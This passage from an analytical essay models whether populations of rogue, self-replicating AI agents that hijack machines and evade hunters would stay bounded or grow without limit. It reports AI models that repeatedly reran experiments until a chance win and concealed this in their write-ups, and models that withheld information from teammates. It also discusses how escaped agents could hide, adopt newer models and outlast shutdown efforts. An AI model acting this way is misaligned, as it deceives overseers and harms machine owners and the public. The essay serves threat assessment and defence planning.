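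In *Agensh*, Microsoft researchers Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) tested much larger groups on a different task. They gave agents six hours to rebuild complex programs without internet access. The agents chose their own tasks without a central coordinator and shared code and findings as they worked. On the five hardest programs, the average share of tests passed rose from 19.3% with one agent to 28.8% with 128. On pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats, the share rose from 33.9% with one agent to 50.9% with 128 and 55.1% with 1,024.

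If the share of tests passed behaved like a chance of success, these gains would imply a β of about 0.026 for the five programs and 0.056 for pandoc, close to the range from SEC-Bench Pro. Groups of a thousand agents can evidently still be useful, but the returns were modest. On pandoc, 1,024 agents passed well under twice as many tests as one agent did.

*Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides a check on how well the formula extrapolates. Its agents post findings to a shared, searchable store, which ranks each finding partly by how often other agents have built on it. An agent sees only a few results at a time, so the amount it reads doesn't increase as the group grows. On a set of mathematical proofs, going from one agent to 16 raised the success rate from 24% to 56%. Fitting β to those two figures predicts 71% for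 128 agents, but the actual rate levelled off just below 60%. On a task of finding contradictions in software manuals, the same method predicts 44%, but the agents reached 50.9%. The formula's prediction was too high in one case and too low in the other over only an eightfold increase in numbers, and going from 16 agents to 463 is a much longer extrapolation.

The other systems that Qi and colleagues tested did worse. On the proofs, a system in which every agent reads every other agent's work performed best with 32 agents and then declined as more were added, much like Crawley and Tanaka's congestion case. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) lists duplicated output, lack of diversity and growing coordination overhead among the explanations for such limits. Since a better way of sharing information removed much of the problem, congestion looks more like a design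 fault that agents could fix than a permanent limit.

A rogue population would also have to cope with constant losses. Qi and colleagues simulated similar losses by making each agent miss four out of five steps at random. Eight agents still solved 22% of the proofs, compared with 2% for one agent under the same conditions. A system that relied on a single coordinator lost more than half its score when agents missed one step in five. The agents in the study always came back, however, and nobody attacked their shared store. Defenders who found such a store could delete it or fill it with false findings.

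### When collaboration stops paying

*Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, Nature Machine Intelligence, 2026) provides some of the strongest evidence against the benefits of adding agents. It compares single agents with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. The best predictor of whether a team would help was how well one agent did alone. In the preprint, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), teams tended to do worse than a single agent once that agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time.

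Results also depended heavily on the type of task. The best team structure improved results by 81% on financial analysis, where agents could research different questions at once. The worst structure reduced results by 70% on a planning task in the game Minecraft, where each step depended on the one before. Adding a rogue unit involves both kinds of work. Agents can easily divide up the search for vulnerable machines, but installing and testing a model on each machine is mostly a sequence of steps.

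The 45% figure would weaken the threshold argument mainly where losses were so high that agents needed to succeed more than about half the time. In the main example, the group starts at a 10% success rate and needs only 20% to break even, well inside the range where teams often help. If a lone agent already succeeded 45% of the time, it would be far above the break-even rate, so the population would grow without any teamwork. Kim and colleagues also describe the 45% figure as a practical rule for choosing between designs, not a universal principle. Their newest models date from 2025.

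More importantly, Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same total computing budget, so each member of a larger team had less to work with. The experiments by Zhan and colleagues are a better guide to a rogue population that hacks a new machine for each new unit, because that population gains computing power as it grows. But a population living off a fixed income, like the one in the full $200 million niche, has to spread the same money over more agents. Kim and colleagues' comparison fits that case well, and it suggests that such a population could become less capable as it grows.

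Collaboration may also help with some sources of income and not others. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) tested the same idea on customer-service tasks and found that a single agent was the better choice at every level of ability measured. Because users reveal what they want a little at a time, agents can't divide the job in advance. The team was also at a disadvantage because its planner couldn't see the details of the tools it was giving instructions about. Still, having more agents might help a rogue population much more with breaking into servers than with serving customers.

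All of this assumes that the agents will cooperate. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested groups of models that shared a goal and lost nothing by helping one another. OpenAI's 2025 model o3 achieved 17% of the best possible group result, while the weaker o3-mini achieved 50%. Several capable models withheld information even though they gained nothing by it. Small rewards for sharing improved results, so developers who train agents to work well in teams for customers may also raise β for any agents that escape.

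## Could agents that improve themselves have any steady level?

Crawley and Tanaka hold each agent's skill fixed, so their threshold depends only on the number of agents. The central claim of the runaway view is broader. It holds that agents can use resources to become more capable, then use that capability to gain more resources. For example, agents with more computing power could use some of it to become better hackers, earners or researchers. Such a population could still reach a steady level, because a loop like this can weaken with each round until it stops.

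### A two-equation illustration

Two simple equations illustrate the argument, though nobody has fitted them to real agents. Let A be the agents' capability, on a scale where a lone unit has a capability of 1. If capability stayed at A, numbers would settle at

N = K·A^a

If numbers stayed at N, capability would settle at

A = N^b

K stands for outside conditions, such as the price of computing and the strength of ordinary defences. The exponent a measures how strongly capability raises population, and b measures how strongly population raises capability. If a is 0.5, agents must become four times as capable to double their steady population. Capability can settle because patches and new defences keep making old methods useless, so agents have to keep working just to maintain their capability. A larger population can do more of that work.

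One turn of the loop changes N units into K·N^(ab), where the product ab is the feedback exponent, g. Suppose a population at its balance point gains 10% more units. If g is 0.5, the excess shrinks to about 4.9% after one turn and 2.4% after two. If g is 1.5, the excess grows to about 15% after one turn and 24% after two.

At the balance point N equals K·N^g, which rearranges to

N = K^(1/(1 − g))

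This level is stable when g is below 1, but when g is above 1 it is a threshold between decline and runaway growth. With g at 1.5 and K at 0.1, the threshold is 100 units. A population of 50 shrinks to 35 and then 21, while one of 200 grows to 283 and then 476. Doubling K would lower the threshold to 25.

So agents that improve themselves can have a steady level, but it may be extremely sensitive to outside conditions. The table shows what happens to a steady population of 10,000 when K doubles, perhaps because computing has become cheaper.

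| Feedback exponent (g) | Numbers multiply by | New steady level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 20,000 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 40,000 |
| 0.8 | 32 | 320,000 |
| 0.9 | 1,024 | 10.2 million |

At g = 0.8, the better conditions directly cause only one doubling. The resulting gain in capability then multiplies the population by another 1.74, the next turn multiplies it by 1.56, and so on. The population needs 16 turns to get within 10% of its new level, so if each turn took three months, it would grow for about four years. A bounded population can therefore still become very large. The same sensitivity can help defenders, since halving K would bring the population from 320,000 back down to 10,000.

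The exponent may also change as the population grows. If it fell from 1.5 to 0.5 once the population in the threshold example passed 10,000 units, any population that started above 100 would grow and eventually settle at a million. Until it reached 10,000, its growth would look exactly like runaway growth.

### How much would capability raise numbers?

For agents on hacked machines, the SIS model gives a as 1/(R − 1) for small changes, if R rises in proportion to capability and the number of hosts stays fixed. So a is 2 when R is 1.5, but only 0.5 when R is 3 and 0.2 when R is 6, because most of the hosts are already occupied. With b at 0.8, g would be 1.6 at an R of 1.5, drop below 1 once R passed 1.8, and reach 0.16 at an R of 6.

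This would change if greater capability also let agents reach new hosts. If doubling the agents' capability also doubled the number of machines they could break into, a would be higher by 1 at every stage. At an R of 3, g would be 1.2 instead of 0.4. Agents living on a fixed total income gain much less from greater capability, unless it lowers their costs or helps them find new sources of money.

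### Returns to research

Economists have studied the other half of the loop, the gain in capability from extra effort, for technology in general. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In its usual form,

rate of improvement = L^λ · A^(1 − β)

Here A is the level of technology and L is research effort. When λ is below 1, people working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. The higher β is, the faster new ideas become harder to find as technology advances. In the long run, technology doubles λ/β times for each doubling of research effort. This ratio, r, is the return to research effort.

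Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a common way to estimate r for AI, which is to divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Efficiency doubles when the same performance takes half as much computing. If efficiency doubled three times while inputs doubled twice, r would be 1.5.

Eth and Davidson argued in 2025 that fully automating AI research could set off a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress speeds up without any new hardware. Software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so a is 1 and g equals r. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* includes a limit on how good software can get,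 so even an explosion eventually stops.

The same r can stand in for b in a rogue population. Suppose patches wipe out a constant share δ of the agents' working methods each month. Capability then settles where improvements just replace what the patches destroy:

L^λ · A^(1 − β) = δA

Solving for A shows that it rises in proportion to L^(λ/β), or L^r. If research effort rises in proportion to the population, b equals r, and the population grows without limit only if a × r is above 1. If a is 0.5, r would have to exceed 2.

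Some knowledge doesn't go out of date, and capability built on it has no steady level, though each doubling can take longer than the last. With β at 1 and a constant research effort, a population that doubled its capability in the first year would need two more years for the next doubling and four for the one after.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close the AI industry is to the threshold. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. AI progress would accelerate by itself only if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate the actual figure at about 9% since coding agents arrived, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, and think it has been rising.

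Nine-fifteenths corresponds to a g of roughly 0.6, at which doubling the outside inputs would eventually multiply the result by almost six. The estimate is shaky. METR examined the question with unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but researchers at both organizations remained significantly uncertain how to interpret much of the evidence, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

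### Would computing power or people hold research back?

A common objection to a software intelligence explosion is that AI research needs experiments, and experiments need chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated how easily AI companies can replace computing power with research labour. In their baseline model the two are strong substitutes, so more and better AI researchers could keep progress going on the same chips. When they accounted for the growing size of experiments on leading AI models, the two became strong complements, meaning extra researchers would achieve little without extra chips. Their data were limited, and the two models support opposite conclusions.

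Unlike a company with fixed hardware, a growing rogue population gains computing power with each new unit on a hacked machine. This weakens the objection for small experiments but does little for large ones, which need thousands of chips with fast connections between them. Hacked machines spread across many buildings can't replace those.

Some algorithms also bring large gains only at large scale. In an example with invented numbers, Davidson supposes that "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of a model for each word, makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a large one four times as efficient. Past estimates of r may therefore be too high, because companies were expanding their training runs while they measured progress. In another invented example, holding computing power fixed cuts an efficiency gain from about 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold, which would lower an r of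 1.2 to about 0.9. Davidson expects a small correction for AI companies, which probably measure progress every few months. Rogue agents that could afford only small training runs would lose much more of the efficiency gain.

Research may also need people. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives the most research that L human researchers could do with unlimited computing power:

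ceiling = L/(1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

The share of research tasks that AI can do is α, and σ, which is below 1 here, measures how easily work on one task makes up for a lack of work on another. If σ is 0.5 and AI can do 90% of the tasks, people using it could achieve up to 100 times as much as they could alone. If AI can do 99% of the tasks, they could achieve up to 10,000 times as much as they could alone.

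A rogue population has no human researchers, so L is zero and the ceiling is zero unless AI can do every task. This probably understates the ceiling, since agents might do the remaining tasks badly or hire people online. Even so, the AI industry could have a high g long before a rogue population did.

### Could a small, hunted population do the research?

Training a leading model from scratch looks beyond a rogue population's means. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reports that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, and that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. An H100 performs roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, so a run of that size would take about 70 million GPU-hours. At $2.50 an hour, that would cost over $170 million, most of a year's income in the $200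 million niche. If 10,000 rogue units had an H100 each, they would need more than nine months, doing nothing else. A run a tenth that size would still take a month, and at the earlier loss rate of one in five per week, the population would lose more than half its original machines in that time.

The account by Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives some support to the runaway view, because a better algorithm is only an idea and a small group might think of it. But Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and it is unclear how much a group could discover with little of it.

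Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this in *TasteVal* on a scale that a rogue population could afford. They gave models eight open-ended research tasks, such as choosing training data, with up to 40 hours on one H100 for each attempt. The model under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent ran them. The best human attempt used 2.3 times as much computing as Claude Opus 5.5 needed to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The model's attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the human experts. The $10,000 that keeps one unit running for a year in the earlier examples would pay for about 35 of the model's attempts.

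Efficiency on these tasks has doubled every three months since December 2025. The quality of the final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up. Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' official submissions for original ideas and found no component that was new to the literature. The human experts' submissions contained none either, so the result reflects the limit of 40 hours on one chip more than a special weakness of AI.

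The tasks also had a clear score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks, the older Claude Opus 5.0 became about half as efficient, but with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance.

Jaffe and Sherburn then put their results into Cunningham and colleagues' model, where choosing better experiments yields more progress from the same chips. If AI directed all the research, progress would sustain itself over most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. If a third of the spending still went to human researchers, progress would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and nowhere in it once experiments took more than about 30% of the budget. Jaffe and Sherburn call these naive extrapolations, partly because research at leading companies uses far more than one chip.

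A harder test gave worse results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method that could match one from a recent paper the models had never seen. In the paper's method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours, worth about $7,500 at the price above. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it slowed training so much that the figure fell to 15% after correcting for time. Claude Fable 5 found no real improvement.

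Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and their write-ups mostly concealed this. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of an AI's research. A rogue population has no such person and could waste weeks spreading a useless "improvement" to every member. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training did better but still fell short of the original result.

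This was a single problem, and models are improving quickly. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* similarly concludes from two case studies that agents make progress where success is easy to check, but that in much AI research it isn't.

Unfortunately, the results of hacking are often easy to check. An attack on a server either gets in or doesn't, and the agent finds out within minutes. A population that is very poor at inventing training methods could therefore still accumulate ways to break into computers, and it wouldn't need large training runs to do so. The evidence from AI research is a reason to doubt that a rogue population would overtake the leading AI companies, but a much weaker reason to doubt that one would get steadily better at spreading.

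Adding units would still bring diminishing returns. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that more time on one machine allows more rounds of learning from results, whereas more machines only allow more experiments in each round. Rogue growth mostly supplies more machines. Doubling the population would therefore make discovery less than twice as fast, which lowers λ and therefore b.

### Defenders improve too

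What matters for breaking into a server is how capable the agents are compared with its defenders. If D is the defenders' capability, the equation for numbers becomes

N = K·(A/D)^a

When a is 1, doubling D has the same effect as halving K. Either change cuts the population to a quarter of its size if g is 0.5, and to a thirty-second if g is 0.8. If both sides become twice as capable, the population stays the same, even though tests of the agents alone would show that they had improved.

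Attacks can also teach defenders. Each break-in that a company notices may expose a method, and one software update can then protect thousands of other companies. If the defenders' capability rises with rogue numbers as N^d, the feedback exponent becomes

g = a(b − d)

If a is 1.5 and b is 0.8, g is 1.2 and the population has no stable level. If d is 0.3, g falls to 0.75 and the population has a stable level. Learning by defenders can therefore keep the population bounded even if the agents improve just as fast as before. Quiet agents would reduce d, because defenders can't learn from break-ins they don't notice.

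A population that relied on its own research would also have to keep up with everyone else's. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that reaching a given capability takes about six times less training compute each year. If r were 1, matching that pace would require the population's research effort to grow sixfold every year, counting any extra work its own improvements made possible. A population that had stopped growing would probably fall further behind each year and then shrink.

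But defenders improve at different rates. A bank can use the newest commercial model to protect its software, while a dentist's old server may go years without an update, as Conficker's long survival showed. If agents need only enough machines to run on, they can ignore the bank and compete only with the least protected owners.

### Better models from outside

Rogue agents could keep up without doing any research by switching to newly released open-weight models. Suppose each model has a strength M, so that capability is M·N^b. The steady level then becomes

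N = (K·M^a)^(1/(1 − g))

The level still rises with M even if agents never improve themselves (b and g are both zero). If a is 1 and the models released each year are twice as strong as the previous year's, a population of 10,000 would reach 320,000 in five years. That would look like exponential growth, but it would stop soon after the releases stopped. If g were 0.5, the same releases would quadruple the population each year, bringing it to about 10 million in five years.

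Outside models are improving fast enough for this to matter. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) studied OpenAI's figures on how well 13 of its models predicted text from the company's own code. Since early 2026, prediction error has fallen about seven times faster than it did from 2022 to 2025. OpenAI's leading models aren't open, so rogue agents would benefit only if others released models with similar gains.

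Some of the progress is already public. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with publicly known methods and public data from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs 3.7 times. Each of their largest runs would take one H100 about seven hours. Their result may not hold for large models, but it suggests that agents could gain years of progress by downloading other people's data and methods.

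More efficient training can also increase the number of hosts, because a model that needs less training for the same ability is often smaller. If the computation needed for training falls sixfold a year, and developers cut model size and training data in equal proportion, models shrink by a factor of about 2.4 each year. Computers that had too little memory for a capable agent could then run one without upgrades.

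A better model can also rescue a population that is dying out, by lowering the critical population. In Crawley and Tanaka's main example, a new model that raised a lone agent's success rate from under 1% to 5% would lower the critical population from 463 to about 136. A group of 200 that had been shrinking for months could start to grow when it switched models. Crawley and Tanaka therefore recommend estimating the critical population again for every new generation of models.

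After a switch, the agents' tools and notes might not work well with the new model, and the model might refuse to continue its predecessor's work, although anyone who holds the weights can try to train it not to refuse. Defenders can adopt the same model too. If both sides adopted it on the same day and gained equally, A/D would stay the same and the population wouldn't rise.

But agents could switch to the new model within hours, while many companies would take months to find and fix the weaknesses it could exploit. Suppose a release doubles the agents' capability at once and the defenders' capability six months later. With a at 1 and g at 0.5, the steady level would be four times as high during those six months. At 10% growth a week, the number of agents would quadruple in about 15 weeks, so they could benefit from much of their lead before the defenders caught up.

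Slower progress at the leading companies would reduce these gains, and some of their scientists have proposed it for other reasons. Kaplan reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested in November 2026 that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. Companies would not pass a limit until they had become better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but points out that pretraining loss doesn't reflect what a model learns in later training. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still release models that were much better at hacking.

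## How much active suppression does a steady level need?

If friction alone keeps R below 1, a rogue population dies out without anyone hunting it. If friction leaves R above 1 but hosts are limited, the population still settles, though perhaps at a level few people would accept, and hunting then determines how high that level is. A steady level requires active suppression only if growth per unit doesn't slow as numbers rise.

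### Three responses and what each one changes

The loss rate m in the SIS equation can be split into friction, f, and active suppression, s:

dN/dt = bN(1 − N/H) − (f + s)N

People can make targets harder to take, which lowers H, b or both. They can leave friction to work, so that s is zero. Or they can hunt units down, which raises s. R is now b/(f + s), and it falls below 1 when

s > b − f

In the earlier example with 100,000 hosts and b at 0.3 per week, a friction rate of 10% a week leaves a steady population of 66,700. To eliminate that population, hunters would have to remove more than an additional 20% of the units each week.

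Hardening can reduce the hunting needed if agents waste attempts on secure hosts, as in the earlier patching example. Securing a third of the hosts would then halve the necessary removals to 10% a week, and securing two-thirds would bring R down to 1 without any hunting. If agents can skip secure hosts, hunters still have to remove 20% a week.

Friction requires no extra effort, but its strength depends partly on the agents. If they became better at paying bills and keeping their access, f might drop to 5% a week, and hunters would have to remove 25% a week to get the same result.

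Holding a population at a chosen size takes less work than eliminating it. The table compares the example above, where crowding slows growth, with Crawley and Tanaka's main example, where teamwork speeds it up. The teamwork column assumes that each joint attempt takes a week and that friction already removes 20% of the units each week.

| Units | Removals needed per week, with crowding | Removals needed per week, with teamwork |
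|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 197 (19.7%) | 21 (2.1%) |
| 10,000 | 1,700 (17%) | 820 (8.2%) |
| 50,000 | 2,500 (5%) | 6,000 (12.1%) |
| 66,700 | 0 | 8,500 (12.8%) |

With crowding, the number of removals needed to hold the population steady peaks at about 3,300 a week, when there are 33,300 units. Defenders who could exceed that rate could shrink a population of any size. With teamwork, both the number and the share of units that defenders must remove keep rising as the population grows.

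In the teamwork case, removing a constant share of the units wouldn't keep the population steady. Removing 8.2% every week would balance growth at 10,000 units, but a small increase in the population would raise the growth rate, and the population would keep growing. So if the runaway view is right, hunters would have to remove a larger share whenever the population rose.

### Why containment can hold for years and then fail

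The spruce budworm, a moth whose caterpillars eat the needles of fir and spruce trees, shows what can happen when a response cannot grow. It is scarce in the forests of eastern North America for decades and then multiplies several hundredfold within a few years. *Qualitative Analysis of Insect Outbreak Systems* (Ludwig, Jones and Holling, 1978) explains this with a model in which birds keep the budworm scarce until it multiplies faster than they can eat it.

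When budworms are rare, birds mostly eat other things and find them only by accident. As budworms become more common, the birds learn to search for them and take a larger share. But each bird can eat only so much, and competition for territory limits the number of birds, so the total they eat levels off. Ludwig and colleagues wrote the change in budworm numbers, B, as

dB/dt = r_B·B(1 − B/K) − βB²/(α² + B²)

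Here r_B is the budworm's growth rate when it is scarce and K is the number that the foliage can feed. The most that the birds can eat in a given time is β, and α is the number of budworms at which they eat half that much. Measuring numbers in multiples of α, so that x = B/α, k = K/α and r = α·r_B/β, gives the condition for balance:

r(1 − x/k) = x/(1 + x²)

The left side is growth per budworm, and the right side is loss per budworm to birds. The loss rises until x reaches 1 and then falls because the birds are nearly full.

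With k = 10 and r = 0.5, the two sides balance when x is about 0.68, 2 or 7.3. The low and high points are stable, and the middle one is a threshold between them. At r = 0.6 the low point no longer exists, and x rises to about 7.9.

The same equation can describe rogue agents and the people hunting them. Suppose there is room for 10,000 units, and hunters can remove at most 200 a week. They remove only 100 a week when there are 1,000 units, because a smaller population attracts less attention and is harder to find. The growth rate in the table is for a very small population, after friction but before hunting.

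| Growth rate per week | r | Where the population can balance |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 0.35 | 390 units (stable) |
| 10% | 0.5 | 680 (stable), 2,000 (unstable), 7,300 (stable) |
| 12% | 0.6 | 7,900 (stable) |

At a growth rate of 10%, the hunters could hold the population at about 680 for years. If a better model then raised the growth rate to 12%, containment would fail, but slowly at first. The population would take about two years to grow from 680 to 2,000, and then about 41 weeks to reach 5,000. Ludwig and colleagues similarly found that budworm numbers take several years to rise noticeably after birds can no longer control them.

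Suppose defenders then brought the growth rate back to 10%. The population would fall back to 680 if they acted before it passed 2,000, but only to 7,300 if they acted after it had reached 7,900. At 680 units, the hunters remove 64 a week, or 9.3% of the population. At 7,300, they remove 196 a week, which is almost their maximum but only 2.7% of the population. Crowding has also slowed growth to 2.7%, so the population stays at that level.

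Returning to the low level takes more effort than staying there would have. With growth at 12%, a capacity of about 215 removals a week would have prevented the escape, but reversing it would take about 313. Defenders could also return growth to 10% and then remove more than 5,300 units in one operation to bring the population below the threshold of 2,000. A smaller clean-up would reduce the population only temporarily, just as the McColo shutdown reduced spam only for a time.

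*Fast and slow advances toward a deeper integration of theory and empiricism* (Abbott, Ji and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two ways an outbreak can start in this model. One is a chance jump over the threshold. In the example, releasing 1,400 agents at once could push the population from 680 to above 2,000 without any change in the growth rate or the hunters' capacity.

The other is a slow drift in outside conditions, which is how budworm outbreaks start in the original model. As a forest matures, the birds have more branches to search, and r rises. Ludwig and colleagues estimated that r reaches between 1.1 and 3.8 in a fully grown forest, above the level of about 0.5 at which birds lose control of the budworm. For rogue agents, the counterpart would be a gradual increase in the number of machines that can run a capable model, with little change from month to month until containment failed.

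A budworm outbreak eventually ends because the insects kill the trees they feed on. Rogue agents don't destroy the computers they run on, so their numbers might stay high indefinitely. In New Brunswick, insecticide spraying that only partly controlled the budworms kept enough trees alive to feed them, which led to what Ludwig and colleagues call a "perpetual outbreak". Partial suppression of rogue agents could have a similar effect if it reduced the damage enough that owners put off securing their machines.

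Biologists dispute whether birds hold budworms at a low, stable level. Régnière, Venier and Welsh (2021), in *Avian Predation in a Declining Outbreak Population of the Spruce Budworm*, put nets around eight tall trees and compared budworm survival inside and outside the nets. As density fell from about 100 larvae per kilogram of foliage to less than one, the share that birds killed rose from almost nothing to over 98%. This supports the idea that plentiful prey overwhelm predators, but the birds showed little sign of losing interest when budworms became rare. Régnière and colleagues also report that an earlier researcher, Royama, found no evidence of separate low and high states in field data and attributed the cycles mainly to parasites and disease.

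The doubts matter less for rogue agents than they might seem. If hunters pursued the last few units as hard as the rest, the low balance point would disappear and small populations would die out. But a large population could still escape control if total removals were limited, as in the earlier example of defenders who could remove no more than 1,000 units a week. Sudden failure depends on that limit, which people could measure for AI incidents without resolving the questions about birds.

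### What limits the response to AI incidents?

To remove a rogue agent, investigators have to notice it, establish that no one controls it, find out where it runs, and persuade or compel someone to shut it down. If a case takes 20 hours of staff time, 100 investigators working 40-hour weeks can handle 200 cases a week, which is the capacity in the example above. If an emergency elsewhere drew away 11 of them, capacity would fall to 178 and the low balance point would disappear. The population would start to grow slowly, and it would return to 680 only if the investigators came back in time.

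Working out who or what is responsible could take up much of that time. In *Infinite Potential*, an exercise run by the American research organisation RAND, participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and attribution emerged as a key need. A team that spends half its time on cases involving human criminals or properly supervised agents has only the other half for rogue agents.

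A lack of legal authority can limit suppression even when there are enough staff. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that once a replicating population is spread across many organisations, no single party can enforce a shutdown everywhere. It also describes "shadow" populations of agents that an organisation believes it has retired but that are still running. Nobody would be looking for these agents, so they would add to the population without adding to the hunters' caseload.

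The response could be far less limited than the birds' appetite, for two reasons. First, some actions remove many units at once. An AI company might cancel thousands of stolen API keys, or a software update might close a hole that many agents rely on. Second, AI tools could do much of the investigation, so that capacity depended more on computing power than on staff. Defenders would have an advantage here because they could rent whole data centres openly. But people would probably still need to decide whether to seize a machine or cut off a customer, and each mistake would leave a legitimate user without service.

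Defenders can also get more out of a fixed capacity by acting where numbers are rising. Canada's early intervention programme sprays areas where budworms are multiplying quickly, to keep them below outbreak levels. *Population control methods in stochastic extinction and outbreak scenarios* found that adaptive threshold harvesting, which removes animals when numbers grow too fast from one generation to the next, reduced or prevented outbreaks from small populations. For rogue agents, a doubling from 500 to 1,000 units might therefore deserve more effort than a steady population of 2,000 elsewhere.

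Suppressing a population in one place isn't enough if its members can move. *An integrated framework to identify and characterize regional‐scale insect dispersal* shows that budworm moths can fly hundreds of kilometres across provincial borders, and calls for provinces to coordinate their control efforts. Rogue agents could cross national borders in seconds, so a country with little capacity to suppress them could keep spreading them to its neighbours.

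### Could anyone shut down hidden agents?

METR doubted in its 2024 threat model that authorities could shut down rogue agents running on many hidden clusters. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that if a model's weights are public and it is small enough to run on a cluster that nobody monitors, stopping people from running it could become effectively impossible. Authorities might still be able to stop the weights from spreading further if only a limited group has them.

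These are good reasons to doubt that anyone could remove every agent, but a bounded population doesn't require that. Units sent out by hidden clusters would have the same effect as repeated escapes. The population outside the clusters would still settle at a steady level if hunting kept its R below 1 and the clusters didn't multiply. Agents that hide well enough to avoid all hunting may also have to add new units cautiously, which would lower b.

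Another reply to METR is that defenders could focus on the supply of computing power. Checking customers who rent chips may be easier than preventing every online fraud that could pay for the chips. But rogue agents don't need enormous data centres, so the checks would have to cover people renting a single server with a few powerful chips. The checks would still miss agents running on hacked machines.

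*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) assesses how ready such controls are. Governments could track shipments of AI chips and inspect data centres with existing technology. Chips that reliably report their own location, and ways to monitor or restrict consumer computers, are much less developed. Barnett and colleagues hope that consumer computers could be exempt, unless sufficiently advanced models have already spread. They warn that controlling dangerous AI after its release would require much more invasive measures and might be impossible.

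### RAND's last resorts

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), published by RAND, examines three extreme measures that the United States might be able to take quickly and on its own if ordinary suppression had already failed. In its scenario, an AI is spreading around the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat.

One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, producing electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics on the ground. This would destroy hosts, reducing H in the growth equation. A strong enough pulse covers only about 100,000 square kilometres, so reaching a tenth of the world's land would take roughly 150 explosions. Buildings could protect many of the computers inside them. The pulses might do more damage to the power grid that people depend on than to the AI, and other nuclear powers could mistake the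 explosions for the start of a war.

Shutting down the internet would instead reduce b, because agents would struggle to reach new machines. Vermeer considers disrupting the systems that direct internet traffic, disrupting the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, and physically disconnecting major hubs and undersea cables. Disrupting the address system looks the most practical, since nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers are based in the United States. But the internet has so many backup routes that a complete shutdown is unlikely, and a capable AI might find ways around a partial one. A shutdown would also harm hospitals, banks and emergency services.

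A shutdown would also leave existing agents running. If it stopped all growth and friction still removed 10% of the units each week, a population of 66,700 would take more than two years to disappear. Some agents, such as those that call an AI company's model over the internet, would stop much sooner. Defenders would have to remove the rest without the internet, which they normally use to coordinate.

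Vermeer's third option is to fight the rogue AI with other software. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto computers and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs, which reduces H. "Hunter/killer" AI would find rogue agents and delete them, which raises s. Vermeer considers such tools more likely to work than the other two options, but still highly speculative. A hunter independent enough to beat a rogue AI might itself escape human control, while one with strict limits might lose. Digital vermin could have the same problem, because the rogue AI could attack a built-in off switch.

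Vermeer concludes that existing tools may not work against an AI that has already spread worldwide, so prevention is essential and governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis. This is a weaker reason to doubt that a more ordinary rogue population could be contained. The study deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre or isolating part of a network, though Vermeer thinks they are likely to be critical to any wider strategy. Ten thousand agents committing fraud would call for police, cloud companies and software patches rather than nuclear weapons.

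Others put more hope in hardening infrastructure against attack. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses a different RAND paper's optimistic view that practical safeguards could protect critical infrastructure even from a superintelligence. If these safeguards worked, they would reduce the harm from agents that nobody controls, including any that hunters never found, and from criminals and hostile governments using AI. But protecting power stations and water systems would do little to reduce the number of hosts, since agents could still run on poorly secured computers elsewhere.

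### Would a ban make matters worse?

In Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball argues against hunting every self-sovereign agent. Ball argues that some will earn money legally, and that a full ban would shut them out of the lawful economy and push them towards crime. Ball compares such a ban to the War on Drugs, which made many of the drug trade's problems worse.

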